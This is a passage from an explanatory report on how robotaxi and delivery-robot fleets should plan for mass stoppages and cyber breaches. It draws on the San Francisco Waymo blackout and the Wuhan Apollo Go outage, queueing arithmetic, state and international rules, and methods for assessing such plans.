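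More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The rest, up to 64, ended in manual retrieval, which explains why SFCTA wrote of at least 63. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a company spokesperson said Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks handled 62 of the retrievals and emergency workers handled two. The city found at least four cases in which its emergency workers had recorded moving a car. Waymo may not have heard about the others.

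SFMTA also counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. Waymos blocked public transport in seven of the 42, in one case for 41 minutes. This count is much lower than 1,593 because it includes only incidents that somebody reported with a location, and city staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. An authority would need the length and location of each stop to judge the harm, but Waymo has not published them.

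### Explanations, the hearing and the changes

A few days after the blackout, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) stressed that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and blamed the delays on a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. That figure shows that the cars could usually handle a dark signal, but one failure can block a street.

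Waymo's later account suggests that the remote staff were overloaded, though some outside experts had first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to them. The difference matters for the contingency plan because hiring more operators would not help a car that cannot reach them.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, did not consider the event unusual. "California loses power all the time," she told Axios. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Cummings called for federal regulation of remote operations, including backup operations for a catastrophic failure. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer whose work with Widen appears above, argued that a company that mishandles a blackout should have to prove it can handle an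 earthquake, and suggested mock disaster drills with city officials. Both Cummings and Koopman wanted extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size.

Cummings seems right that the blackout was foreseeable, since Waymo had designed its cars for dark signals and been through smaller outages. The company apparently didn't anticipate how many requests a large fleet would send in a large outage. An earthquake would be even harder to handle, because it could damage roads and mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Software that recognises a blackout would solve only part of that problem.

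On 2 March 2026 a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, questioned Waymo. The company apologised, and its incident response manager, Sam Cooper, took "full responsibility for the communication gaps". Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's head of emergency management, objected that emergency workers were becoming "default roadside assistance". Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify depending on operators in the Philippines during a local emergency. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, replied that their location had made no difference and that the company could add operators as demand rose. Supervisor Myrna Melgar concluded that Waymo's support was adequate for ordinary days but not for disasters.

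By then Waymo had added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. The company told the supervisors that it had also trained its hotline staff further, begun sorting problems by urgency and improved its staffing for large incidents. It would not say how many staff it had added or how long its cars had obstructed traffic. The alert and the regional marking directly address the cause that Waymo identified, but there is no public test of whether they would be enough or how the company would cope with a different kind of emergency.

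The city had also had a smaller warning on 8 June 2025, when its dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency and spent 38 minutes on the line without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. In its filing, SFMTA asked the state to require emergency plans that match the size of the fleet, consultation with local agencies, tabletop exercises and, on request, road exercises.

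### The arithmetic of a queue

Remote help can run out quickly, as an invented example shows. A company has 20 operators who each take one minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour. Its 1,500 cars normally each ask for help once every two hours, for a total of 750 requests an hour. During a blackout, each car asks four times an hour, which raises the total to 6,000, so the backlog initially grows by 4,800 requests an hour.

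In queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, the *offered load* is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the average time each one takes, in hours. On a normal day it is 750 × 1/60 = 12.5, enough to keep 12.5 operators busy, so the 20 on duty are busy 62.5% of the time. During the blackout the load is 6,000 × 1/60 = 100, enough work for five times the staff on duty.

Waiting times get long well before the staff are fully busy, because requests arrive in clumps. Under the usual assumptions (random arrivals and varying handling times), the average wait is about a third of a second when 12.5 of 20 operators are busy on average, and about 45 seconds when 19 are. An applicant who reports only the average wait on a normal day has therefore shown very little about how much more work its staff could take on.

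The backlog cannot keep growing by 4,800 requests an hour, because cars that are already waiting send no new requests. The queue levels off when the moving cars send as many requests as the operators can answer. If each moving car sends four requests an hour and the operators answer 1,200 an hour, the queue levels off with 300 cars moving and 1,200 stopped, each for about an hour. The number stopped after t hours is roughly 1,200 × (1 − e^(−4t)), so about 760 cars are stopped after fifteen minutes.

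The company can add staff, reduce the number of requests or take cars off the road. The table shows each remedy applied to the same invented fleet.

| Remedy | Requests an hour if every car is moving | Cars stopped once the queue settles | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1,200 | 60 minutes |
| Twice the operators (40) | 6,000 | 900 | 23 minutes |
| Half the requests per car (two an hour) | 3,000 | 900 | 45 minutes |
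| Half the fleet (750 cars) | 3,000 | 450 | 23 minutes |
| All of these together | 1,500 | About 25, all being answered | About a minute |

Adding *more staff* keeps a person involved in the decision, but the company would need about 100 operators to keep up, and they would have to start within minutes. Operators who come in from home will arrive after the queue has formed. A national company can borrow operators from other cities if few units there need help at the time.

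Having the cars make fewer requests is probably the cheapest remedy. A single decision that a whole district has lost power can replace thousands of questions about individual traffic lights. However, this removes a human check when the streets are most disorderly, so the company should have to show that its cars can safely cross junctions where the lights are out without asking for help. It also helps only in emergencies that the software was designed to handle.

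*Withdrawing the fleet* works whatever the cause, if the cars can still move. But cars returning to the depot still have to cross dark junctions, so sending them all back at once would add to the traffic and barely reduce requests for help at first. It is better to park most of them out of the way and bring them in by stages. Waymo did this, in "waves", but the city still received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Reports can lag behind events, but the timing also fits the fact that ending passenger trips does not take the cars off the streets.

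Each remedy depends on an early trigger. In the invented fleet, a manager who takes an hour to decide acts after nearly all the damage has happened. A rule such as "stop accepting trips when the average answer takes more than a minute" would help, especially if the person on duty can apply it without a meeting. A company could also start withdrawing cars as soon as the power company reports a large outage, before any car requests help.

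The cars that need a visit from a crew form a second, slower queue. If eight crews take 45 minutes for each car, 64 cars keep them busy for six hours. Those 64 cars accounted for only 4% of the stops in San Francisco, but they may have accounted for a large share of the time that cars spent blocking the road.

### Wuhan, where the remote link was the problem

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the road in Wuhan. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the first cars stopped at 8:57 p.m. and mentions minor collisions but no injuries. A traffic police officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), while a Chinese commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives 80 to 100.

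One passenger spent nearly two hours in a car on a ring road with lorries passing on both sides. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a video of the car's help screen cutting off call after call. Another passenger reached an agent within seconds, heard that the network had failed and got out. The emergency button gave passengers quite different results during the same event, so an assessor who tries it once on a normal day learns little.

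According to 数智研究社, the cars stopped where they were because they had lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers. The police said only that it was a system failure. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu had still not published the cause or its remedies when the service returned to some outer districts in August. If 数智研究社's account is right, extra operators would not have helped, because the cars could not receive their answers. Each car may have carried out its fallback as designed, which suggests that a fallback meant for one disconnected car is a poor choice when a hundred lose contact on a ring road.

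Chinese authorities suspended new robotaxi permits for several months. A draft of a compulsory national standard, completed in June, requires a car to respond reasonably with its own equipment when the connection is unstable or remote help fails. An assessor could test this by cutting the link to several cars at once, in traffic on a closed course, and watching where they stop.

### What California has required since July 2026

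California's new rules answer several of the complaints from San Francisco, although some of them go back to a state law of 2024. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state motor vehicle department's rule for commercial service, applies these duties from 1 July 2026 to cars and light vans that can drive without a person ready to take over. The manufacturer must certify that:

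- staff answer a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials within 30 seconds, whenever a vehicle is on a public road, and know the vehicle's situation;
- officials near a vehicle can talk to such staff through a two-way voice device, also within 30 seconds;
- the staff can immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs;
- the company directs its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an emergency geofencing message, an electronic notice from an official that marks the area on a map.

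If a vehicle has an override system, police and firefighters must be able to use it to move or immobilise the vehicle, and the manufacturer must train them. The application must also include a *first responder interaction plan*, which tells emergency crews how to deal with the vehicle. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the manufacturer must update the plan every year.

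The telephone duty is clear and probably inexpensive to meet. San Francisco's dispatchers made 31 calls in about five hours, or one every ten minutes. Even if other callers doubled that number, a few people who did nothing else could have answered almost all of them promptly. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, which is a good reason to give the two jobs to separate staff.

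However, the rule requires staff who are able to move a vehicle but sets no time for moving it, so a company can comply by hiring people who answer at once and then wait for an overloaded colleague. Similarly, the two-minute limit applies to sending the direction to the fleet, so a car stuck at a dark junction inside the area may still be there much later. None of these duties specifies how many operators a fleet of a given size must have.

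Another part of the rule comes closer to addressing the danger that a single cause could disable many vehicles at once. For vehicles without a driver, the manufacturer must monitor the communication link continuously, using a redundant network, and describe what happens if the link fails or deteriorates. It must also describe how it will deal with vehicles that have reached a minimal risk condition, including who does what. The rule requires only a written description, and an applicant could satisfy it by describing well how it would handle one stranded car, but the department could ask how it would handle 500 at once.

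The geofencing power lets local officials clear cars from a fire or flood without having to call the mayor, but it does not let them halt a whole fleet. The department can immediately restrict or suspend a permit over an imminent hazard. In November 2026, it barred Waymo from the state's freeways (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

Crowds can also leave many cars in a fleet needing help at once, because their batteries can run low at the same time. Several Waymos ran out of battery in heavy traffic during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and tow trucks had to fetch them. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that a congressman from the area then proposed a federal law on hotlines and training for emergency crews.

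### The lighter rules in Texas

Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) also requires a company that carries passengers or goods without a driver to submit a plan for emergency crews to the state's public safety department. The plan must explain how to reach a "fleet support specialist" who is available while the vehicle operates, how to remove and tow the vehicle safely, and how to recognise whether it is driving itself. The company must also state that the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails.

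The law sets no time limit for the specialist to answer and does not require an exercise or a geofencing service. The motor vehicle department "shall approve" an application once it has verified that the papers meet the rules, so an official who doubts that the specialist will answer has little ground to refuse it. Public access to the plans partly makes up for this, because fire departments can compare them. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 plans from companies including Waymo, Tesla and Aurora.

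Texas began enforcing these requirements in late spring 2026. Texas DMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026) explains to police officers that, apart from paperwork lapses, the state can act only against operation that has caused or is likely to cause serious bodily injury. The state must first give the company a reasonable period to correct the problem. Fifty robotaxis that block a street for an evening might not meet the injury test. Cities cannot act in the state's place, because the law forbids them to regulate the operation of automated vehicles.

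On 1 March 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. If that happened again under the new law, the ambulance crew would have a plan that told them how to contact the company. In California, the company would also have to answer within 30 seconds.

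## Security breaches

The stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan appear to have been unintentional, but an attacker who breaks into a fleet can wait for an evening when the remote operators are already busy and then act on every vehicle at once.

An intruder can also falsify the information that responders rely on. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the international rule for approving the cyber security of vehicles, lists threats that manufacturers must consider, including altered diagnostic data and deleted or altered event logs. Stuxnet, the attack on the Iranian enrichment plant, showed operators recordings of normal readings while it damaged the centrifuges. Staff can usually trust their screens when responding to a burnt-out motor, but when responding to a breach they need some evidence that does not pass through the affected system, such as a phone call from someone standing next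 to the robot.

Several tools in a contingency plan are dangerous if an intruder controls them. Someone who gains control of the remote stop command can block streets. Someone who takes over the update system can install altered software on a whole fleet overnight, or hold back the update that would remove it. A false geofencing message could empty a district of vehicles or send them all down the same road. California's two-minute limit for acting on such messages leaves little time to check that one is genuine. The UN list covers tampering with remote immobilisers and updates, as well as abuse by a company's own staff.

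### The dilemma over the stop command

A company needs a remote stop command to contain an intruder who has taken over its vehicles. If every vehicle must obey the command, anyone who steals the credentials can halt the fleet, perhaps leaving some vehicles on a railway crossing. If vehicles may ignore it, however, the company cannot be sure of containing the intruder.

A lost radio link raises the same problem. If vehicles stop whenever they lose contact, a jammer can halt them too, but if they carry on, the company cannot stop them by cutting the connection.

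*Authentication* means the vehicle checks whether a command comes from someone entitled to send it. This blocks commands from people without credentials, but not from a dishonest employee or someone who has stolen valid credentials.

*Two-person approval* makes theft harder, but less so when both controllers' credentials are stored together. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thief has a 2% chance of obtaining each of two controllers' credentials in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of getting both is 0.04%. If half of each controller's risk comes from a break-in at the server that holds both sets, the chance is about 1%, or 25 times as high. The second approval also takes time, and a night shift may have only one controller. A company could let one person stop up to ten vehicles and require two people to stop more than ten or to restart any.

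*Local limits* are rules that the vehicle applies to every command, whoever sends it. A delivery robot, for example, might be limited to walking pace and finish crossing a road before obeying a command to stop. An intruder could then park the fleet along the kerb, which would be a nuisance but unlikely to injure anyone. The limits only help if an intruder cannot rewrite them through a remote update. Protecting them in this way also makes them harder to correct when they turn out to be wrong, as Cruise's rule about pulling over did.

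Pavement robots should probably obey an authenticated stop command within such limits, because an orderly false stop does much less harm than a moving fleet that nobody can halt. This does not apply to an insulin pump or a drone in flight, where stopping can itself be deadly. An assessor can ask the applicant what is the most harm a thief could do with the stop command alone, and how the company would contain vehicles that ignored it.

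### Two flaws in real machines

The best-known demonstration on a car dates from July 2015. Two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, worked from a house in St. Louis while a *Wired* reporter drove a Jeep Cherokee on a motorway several miles away. They used the entertainment system's mobile connection to disable the accelerator, and the Jeep slowed to a crawl in traffic. They also disabled its brakes at low speed in a car park. The reporter had agreed to the test but did not know what they would do.

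The researchers had warned the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, months earlier. It had already released a software fix, but owners had to install it from a USB stick or visit a dealer. Within days of the article, the company recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. The mobile network, Sprint, also blocked the route the researchers had used, which protected cars whose owners had not installed the fix. A contingency plan should therefore include the network operator's emergency number.

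In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several four-legged and humanoid robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. The robots used Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, for their initial set-up, and all relied on the same built-in encryption key. Anybody within range who knew the key could take full control of a robot. An infected robot could also infect others nearby without using the internet, so cutting the mobile connection would not have contained the flaw.

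The researchers said Unitree had stopped answering them in July. After the disclosure, the company said it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them. The researchers demonstrated the flaw, but no attack using it is known. It matters for recovery because a company that responds to a breach by collecting all its robots in one depot could spread the infection to the healthy ones.

### Responding to a fleet breach, step by step

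*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's current general guide to computer incidents. When NIST published the previous edition in 2012, organisations usually finished responding within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new edition advises on what a response has to achieve and leaves out detailed procedures because they change too often and vary too much between organisations. The contingency guide by Swanson and colleagues adds advice on keeping services going. A company with machines that move among people also has to check each step of its response for physical danger.

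Suppose the delivery company has 200 robots, and 150 of them are on the street at 5 p.m. on a Thursday. Twelve stop on crossings within a minute. The controller's screen shows all twelve parked at the depot. The company doesn't know that somebody stole a maintenance contractor's password 35 days ago.

The first sign of the breach is a call from a shopkeeper who can see one of the robots. Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations give outsiders a way to report incidents and take those reports seriously. They also recommend continually copying logs to a small number of separate servers, which makes it harder for an intruder to alter every copy. The call contradicts what the controller sees on the screen, and that should be enough to trigger the plan, even though the controller cannot yet rule out an ordinary software fault.

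The controller then has to decide how far to trust the system. The screen is wrong about twelve robots, so it may be wrong about the other 188. Nelson and colleagues warn against checking only the known targets, because an incident can continue unnoticed elsewhere. Staff should treat every robot, the update server and the company's internal messages as unsafe until there is evidence otherwise. They can still use ordinary telephones and send people to check the robots.

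The company can *isolate* the fleet by having the mobile operator cut its data connection. Nelson and colleagues suggest authorising outside providers in advance to contain certain incidents automatically. But these robots stop wherever they are when they lose contact, so if they spend 5% of their time on crossings, cutting the link leaves about seven more of them in traffic. The controller could first spend three minutes directing the robots to the kerb, if they still respond to commands. If the intruder keeps stopping twelve a minute on crossings, that delay strands up to 36. Cutting the link at once looks better unless the intruder has already finished stopping robots, which the controller cannot know. A local limit that made robots clear the crossing before stopping would have avoided most of this problem, provided the intruder had not altered it.

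To gather evidence, some organisations let an intruder continue in a closed-off copy of the system. Nelson and colleagues call this delay potentially dangerous and advise consulting the legal department first. A company whose robots operate among pedestrians would find the delay very hard to justify. Investigators also want the robots left untouched to preserve their memory, while the police want them off the crossings. People's safety should come first, but workers can meet both needs if they can move a robot without switching it off. A brake that any passer-by can release also helps, though it makes the robot easier to steal.

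To *keep essential service running*, the company must rank its services beforehand. Swanson and colleagues call this a business impact analysis. It includes a maximum tolerable downtime for each process, the longest outage that managers can accept. Most of the company's robots carry meals, but a few carry prescriptions that patients need within four hours. Bicycle couriers can deliver the prescriptions using a printed list. Meals can wait, which reduces the pressure to put robots back on the street.

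The company must *remove the intruder* from all its systems. It disables the contractor's account, deletes the altered software, replaces the other passwords and fixes the weakness that let the intruder move from the contractor's account to the robots. If it cleans only the twelve robots that stopped, the intruder can return through another robot.

Next, the technicians *restore from a known good state*. Nelson and colleagues advise checking backups for signs of compromise, and say that a very sophisticated intrusion may require new hardware. The company keeps backups for only 30 days, so every copy dates from after the theft and may be compromised. The technicians therefore use the manufacturer's original software from seven weeks ago. This improves security but brings back a safety problem, because that version lacks a later correction for the glare of headlamps on wet roads. The robots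 have to stay off wet streets until the technicians have checked and reinstalled the correction.

A remote update would be quicker, but it would use the system the intruder may have controlled. If each robot takes 40 minutes by hand, four technicians need about 33 hours each, or roughly four working days. A plan to restore full service by the next morning is therefore unrealistic unless the company can borrow many more technicians.

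The company then has to prove that the whole fleet is clean. Checking a sample is a weak test. If five of the 200 robots still carry the intruder's software and the company checks 20 at random, it has about a 59% chance of missing all five. It needs to check every robot, preferably by using separate equipment to compare the robot's software with the manufacturer's reference copy, because an altered robot may report that it is uncompromised. Nelson and colleagues also say that an organisation should correct the root causes before it puts restored equipment to work.

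The company can restart with ten robots in a quiet district in daylight, and staff should watch them closely in case the intruder tries again. Someone who is not responsible for sales should approve each expansion. Nelson and colleagues recommend setting criteria for declaring the recovery over. One criterion here might be two weeks without unexplained commands. An assessor can test much of this plan in advance by asking how old the oldest clean backup is and how many robots the technicians can restore in a day.

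### What the approval rules require

The UNECE regulation applies to cars, lorries, trailers, motorcycles and some other vehicles with electronic control units. Before approval, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its *cyber security management system*, the processes it uses to find and deal with threats. The certificate lasts up to three years. The authority checks documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, focusing on high risks. The vehicle must also provide data that let investigators analyse an attack.

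After approval, the manufacturer must monitor vehicles in use and deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not define. It must also report to the authority at least once a year. These duties last as long as vehicles of that type are in use, even after production ends. A German paper of May 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, raises the question of what happens when a manufacturer closes and can no longer carry them out. The problem would be particularly serious for a robotaxi that depends on its maker's servers for repairs.

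The engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 sets out some of what a plan should contain. It calls for a cyber security incident response plan that covers remedial actions, responsibilities, communication and criteria for closing the incident. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, manufacturers can map the UN requirements closely to this standard. The UN regulation mentions the standard only in a footnote, as an example of what assessors should know. The regulation's main text requires tests of a vehicle's protections but doesn't require a rehearsal of the manufacturer's response.

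The European Union's aviation rules, known as Part-IS, cover recovery in more detail. They have applied to airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic services, among others, since 22 February 2026. A companion regulation has covered aircraft designers, aircraft manufacturers and airports since October 2025. The rules cover companies that provide traffic services to drones, but not most drone operators. An organisation must detect incidents that could affect aviation safety, respond to them, and bring the affected systems to a safe state within a recovery time it has set in advance. Because the organisation chooses this time itself, much as cloud providers do under FedRAMP, an assessor needs to ask how it arrived at the figure. The organisation must normally report a serious incident within 72 hours.

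Section 524B of the US food and drug law covers medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet, and has applied to new applications since 29 March 2023. The manufacturer must submit a plan to find and address vulnerabilities after sale, list the device's software components, and provide updates. It must fix critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, and others on a regular cycle that it can justify. The law sets no deadline in days, possibly because a rushed update to a device such as an insulin pump could hurt more patients than the flaw it was meant to fix.

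The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets the firmest deadlines, but they concern reporting. According to the European Commission's page *Cyber Resilience Act*, since 11 September 2026 manufacturers of connected products have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability or that a severe incident has affected a product's security. A full notification is due within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident. Introducing malicious code into a product can count as a severe incident, according to TechTarget.

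Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) notes that the reporting duties also cover products already on the market, while most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The reporting duties continue after the manufacturer stops supporting a product. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that a customer's complaint or a press report can start the reporting period. If the delivery company calls the robots' manufacturer at 6 p.m. on Thursday and the manufacturer recognises a severe incident, its early warning is due by 6 p.m. on Friday and the full notification by 6 p.m. on Sunday. The technicians would still be restoring robots by then, and the manufacturer could meet every deadline even if the robots were still standing on the crossings.

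The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act, excludes medical devices, approved motor vehicles, certified aviation products and marine equipment covered by EU law. Mondaq's *Exclusions and Transitional Scope Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act* says that the exclusions were meant to avoid duplicating other rules, and that vehicle systems sold separately remain covered. As a result, a carmaker may have to report yearly under the UN regulation while a maker of pavement robots must report within 24 hours, although a hijacked car is far more dangerous. Other laws may require the carmaker to report sooner, but the cyber security approval does not set a deadline in hours.

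| Rule | Who must prepare | Deadline for dealing with the problem | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle manufacturers | "Reasonable timeframe" | At least once a year |
| Part-IS | Most aviation organisations | Recovery time set by the organisation | Normally 72 hours |
| Section 524B | Makers of connected medical devices | As soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities | None in this section |
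| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of other connected products | No fixed number of days | 24 hours, then 72 hours |

### Whether planned response times are still short enough

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks carried out with AI. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes how attackers combine cheap AI models with software built for testing defences. The software looks for weaknesses in everything an organisation has connected to the internet and tries to exploit them in quick succession. The main changes were in speed, persistence and cost. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses or the methods, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

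An attacker targeting a healthcare organisation in Argentina gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a weakness, according to an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike whom Johnson quotes. This is a single case, and getting into a healthcare organisation's computers is different from controlling a fleet of vehicles, but the 90 minutes can serve as a rough time against which to check a plan.

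Suppose the delivery company's monitoring raises an alarm ten minutes after such an attack begins. Its plan allows 30 minutes for an engineer to respond, an hour to investigate and 30 minutes to get a manager's approval before anyone isolates the system. The company therefore isolates the system 130 minutes after the attack begins, when the attacker has been inside for 40 minutes. Removing the manager's approval reduces the total to 100 minutes, which is still too long. If the engineer can also isolate the system before investigating, the total falls to 40 minutes and the attacker may never get in. The same change of order would have helped Knight Capital.

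Early detection of attacks is realistic for now. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC considers these tools noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may be harder to detect. The agency also says that attackers can now find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. A company that reviews its old passwords once a year can therefore no longer assume that it will find them before attackers do.

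Nelson and colleagues suggest considering automatic containment. For moving machines, this raises the stop-command dilemma again, because an attacker could deliberately set off alarms to stop the fleet. Martin also reports a warning from the NCSC's David Chismon that autonomous AI defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. A sensible compromise is to automate only measures that do little harm if the alarm is false. The system could block new logins, freeze software updates and refuse commands to go faster, while the robots finish their trips. A person on duty would decide whether to stop the fleet, with authority to do so immediately.

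Manufacturers also have more weaknesses to repair. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that developers had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, in one month. Each repair to a vehicle's software can introduce a safety fault, so the manufacturer needs time to test it. Under the UN regulation, the manufacturer must also notify the authority of changes that affect a vehicle's cyber security performance, and the authority may ask for further tests. An authority could save time by agreeing in advance which urgent repairs, other than those that affect the brakes or steering, may be released before a full reassessment.

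## Assessing the plan before deployment

Before the delivery company puts its robots on the street, the permit office has to decide whether the company's contingency plan would work. The office can accept the company's word, read the plan, question the staff, or break something and watch what happens. Methods later in this list generally give stronger evidence and cost more. The methods also differ in whether they test the robots or the staff, so a company can do well on one and badly on another.

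### Statements and documents

An applicant's *certification*, a signed statement that it meets a requirement, is the weakest evidence. It gives the authority someone to hold responsible if the statement is false, and a manager who might face prosecution has a reason to check before signing. This works reasonably well for facts, such as whether an emergency telephone line exists, but badly for predictions, because a manager can sincerely certify that the staff could handle a break-in and be wrong.

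*Document review* can show whether a plan covers the required subjects and whether its parts are consistent. For example, an official may notice that the night rota has one field worker while the plan sends two to every stranded robot. The review is much more useful if the official also rings the emergency number at three in the morning or drives the plan's ten-minute route in rush hour, though even these checks can't show what the staff would do under pressure.

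An *audit of the safety management system* examines how the company finds hazards, assigns responsibility and follows up problems. A good auditor traces a few past incidents to see who reported each one, who decided what to do, and whether anybody checked that the change worked. At Knight Capital, an auditor who traced the test-data error of October 2011 might have found that the firm had corrected one system without looking at the others. Germany's vehicle authority, KBA, requires this step before it will approve a driverless vehicle. According to its *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*, the manufacturer must first have a certificate for its safety management system. An audit shows how a company usually works, but even a well-run company may have a poor plan for an event it has never experienced.

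*Review of the safety case* goes further, because the reviewer can take each claim and ask what would make it false. For example, the claim that no robot blocks a carriageway for longer than ten minutes may depend on no more than two robots being stranded at once, and somebody then has to justify that assumption. But the person who writes a safety case sets out to show that the system is safe, and may not look hard for evidence that it isn't.

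Safety assessments can go badly wrong. In September 2006 a British military Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, largely because those involved assumed that an aircraft with some thirty years of service was safe. A reviewer could have found by counting that more than 40% of the hazards in the safety case were still open and more than 30% were unclassified.

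### Breaking things on purpose

*Fault injection* means causing a fault deliberately to see how the system responds. In simulation, a tester can feed the software a frozen camera image, a late brake signal or a position that is ten metres off. With ten components, 20 moments of failure and 50 street scenes, testing single faults takes 10,000 runs, and testing simultaneous pairs takes another 45,000. A computer can do this in a few days without putting anyone at risk. Plausible but wrong data is usually a better test than a dead sensor, which the software can easily detect.

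A simulation can prove that a fallback mishandles a fault, but it can prove that the fallback is safe on the street only if the simulated brakes, sensors and pedestrians behave like real ones. To check that they do, the tester should repeat a sample of the runs on a track and compare the results. A simulation also covers only the faults that somebody thought to include.

A *track test* uses the real machine. The tester covers a camera, pulls a fuse or cuts the radio link, then records where the vehicle stops and what it does next. The test includes physical details that a simulation may lack, such as worn brakes or a wet road. Cruise's software would probably have failed a track test with a dummy trapped under the car, but someone would have had to think of that test. Tracks also have few other road users and usually have room for only a few vehicles, so testers can learn little there about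 what happens when a whole fleet stops.

In a *penetration test*, hired specialists try to break into the system within agreed limits. A successful break-in proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt proves little, because the testers may have had two weeks and an attacker can take two years. A test can also miss flaws that fall outside its limits. One that covered only the internet connection of the Unitree robots, for example, would have missed the Bluetooth flaw. The most useful results for judging a contingency plan are whether the defenders noticed the break-in, how long they took to isolate the system, and whether they could still isolate it after the testers had taken over the stop command. The European Union's law on digital resilience in finance requires some large financial firms to undergo such tests on their live systems at least every three years. Testing a fleet this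 way while it operates among pedestrians would be reckless, but testers could attack the company's live office systems and use a few robots on closed ground.

### Rehearsing with people

In a *table-top exercise*, the people named in the plan talk through an invented emergency while a facilitator adds complications. It takes half a day and is good at exposing disagreements about authority. For example, the fire commander may believe that she can order the robots out of a street, while the company believes that only its duty manager can. But participants can only guess how long each step would take, and they tend to say "I would ring the towing contractor" and move on without checking whether the contractor answers on Sundays.

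A *full-scale exercise* replaces the guesses with measurements. Staff drive the van, fit the brake key and meet the real police officers at the crossing. International standards require airports to hold one at least every two years. Such exercises are expensive, and organisers tend to choose a convenient date and a manageable emergency. An unannounced start and a scenario written by the authority help to counter this tendency.

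Rehearsing the San Francisco blackout would have been fairly cheap. A company can put extra staff in charge of the real cars, send the usual shift of remote operators simulated requests from a thousand imaginary cars, and measure how long the operators take to answer. This *load test* needs no track and blocks no streets. Its main weakness is that the company has to guess how many requests the cars will send, so the assessor should also ask how many it takes before the answers become too slow.

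### How many successful trials are enough

Suppose a fallback works with probability R in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is R^n. To show with 95% confidence that R is at least 99%, the tester needs a series so long that a fallback with a reliability of exactly 99% would have no more than a 5% chance of getting through it without a failure:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

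The tester therefore needs 299 trials without a failure to show 99% reliability. Showing 90% would take only 29 trials, while showing 99.9% would take 2,995. At 15 minutes each, 299 track tests take about 75 hours, which is feasible, but 2,995 would take more than four months of eight-hour working days. If the tester decides beforehand to allow one failure, showing 99% reliability takes 473 trials.

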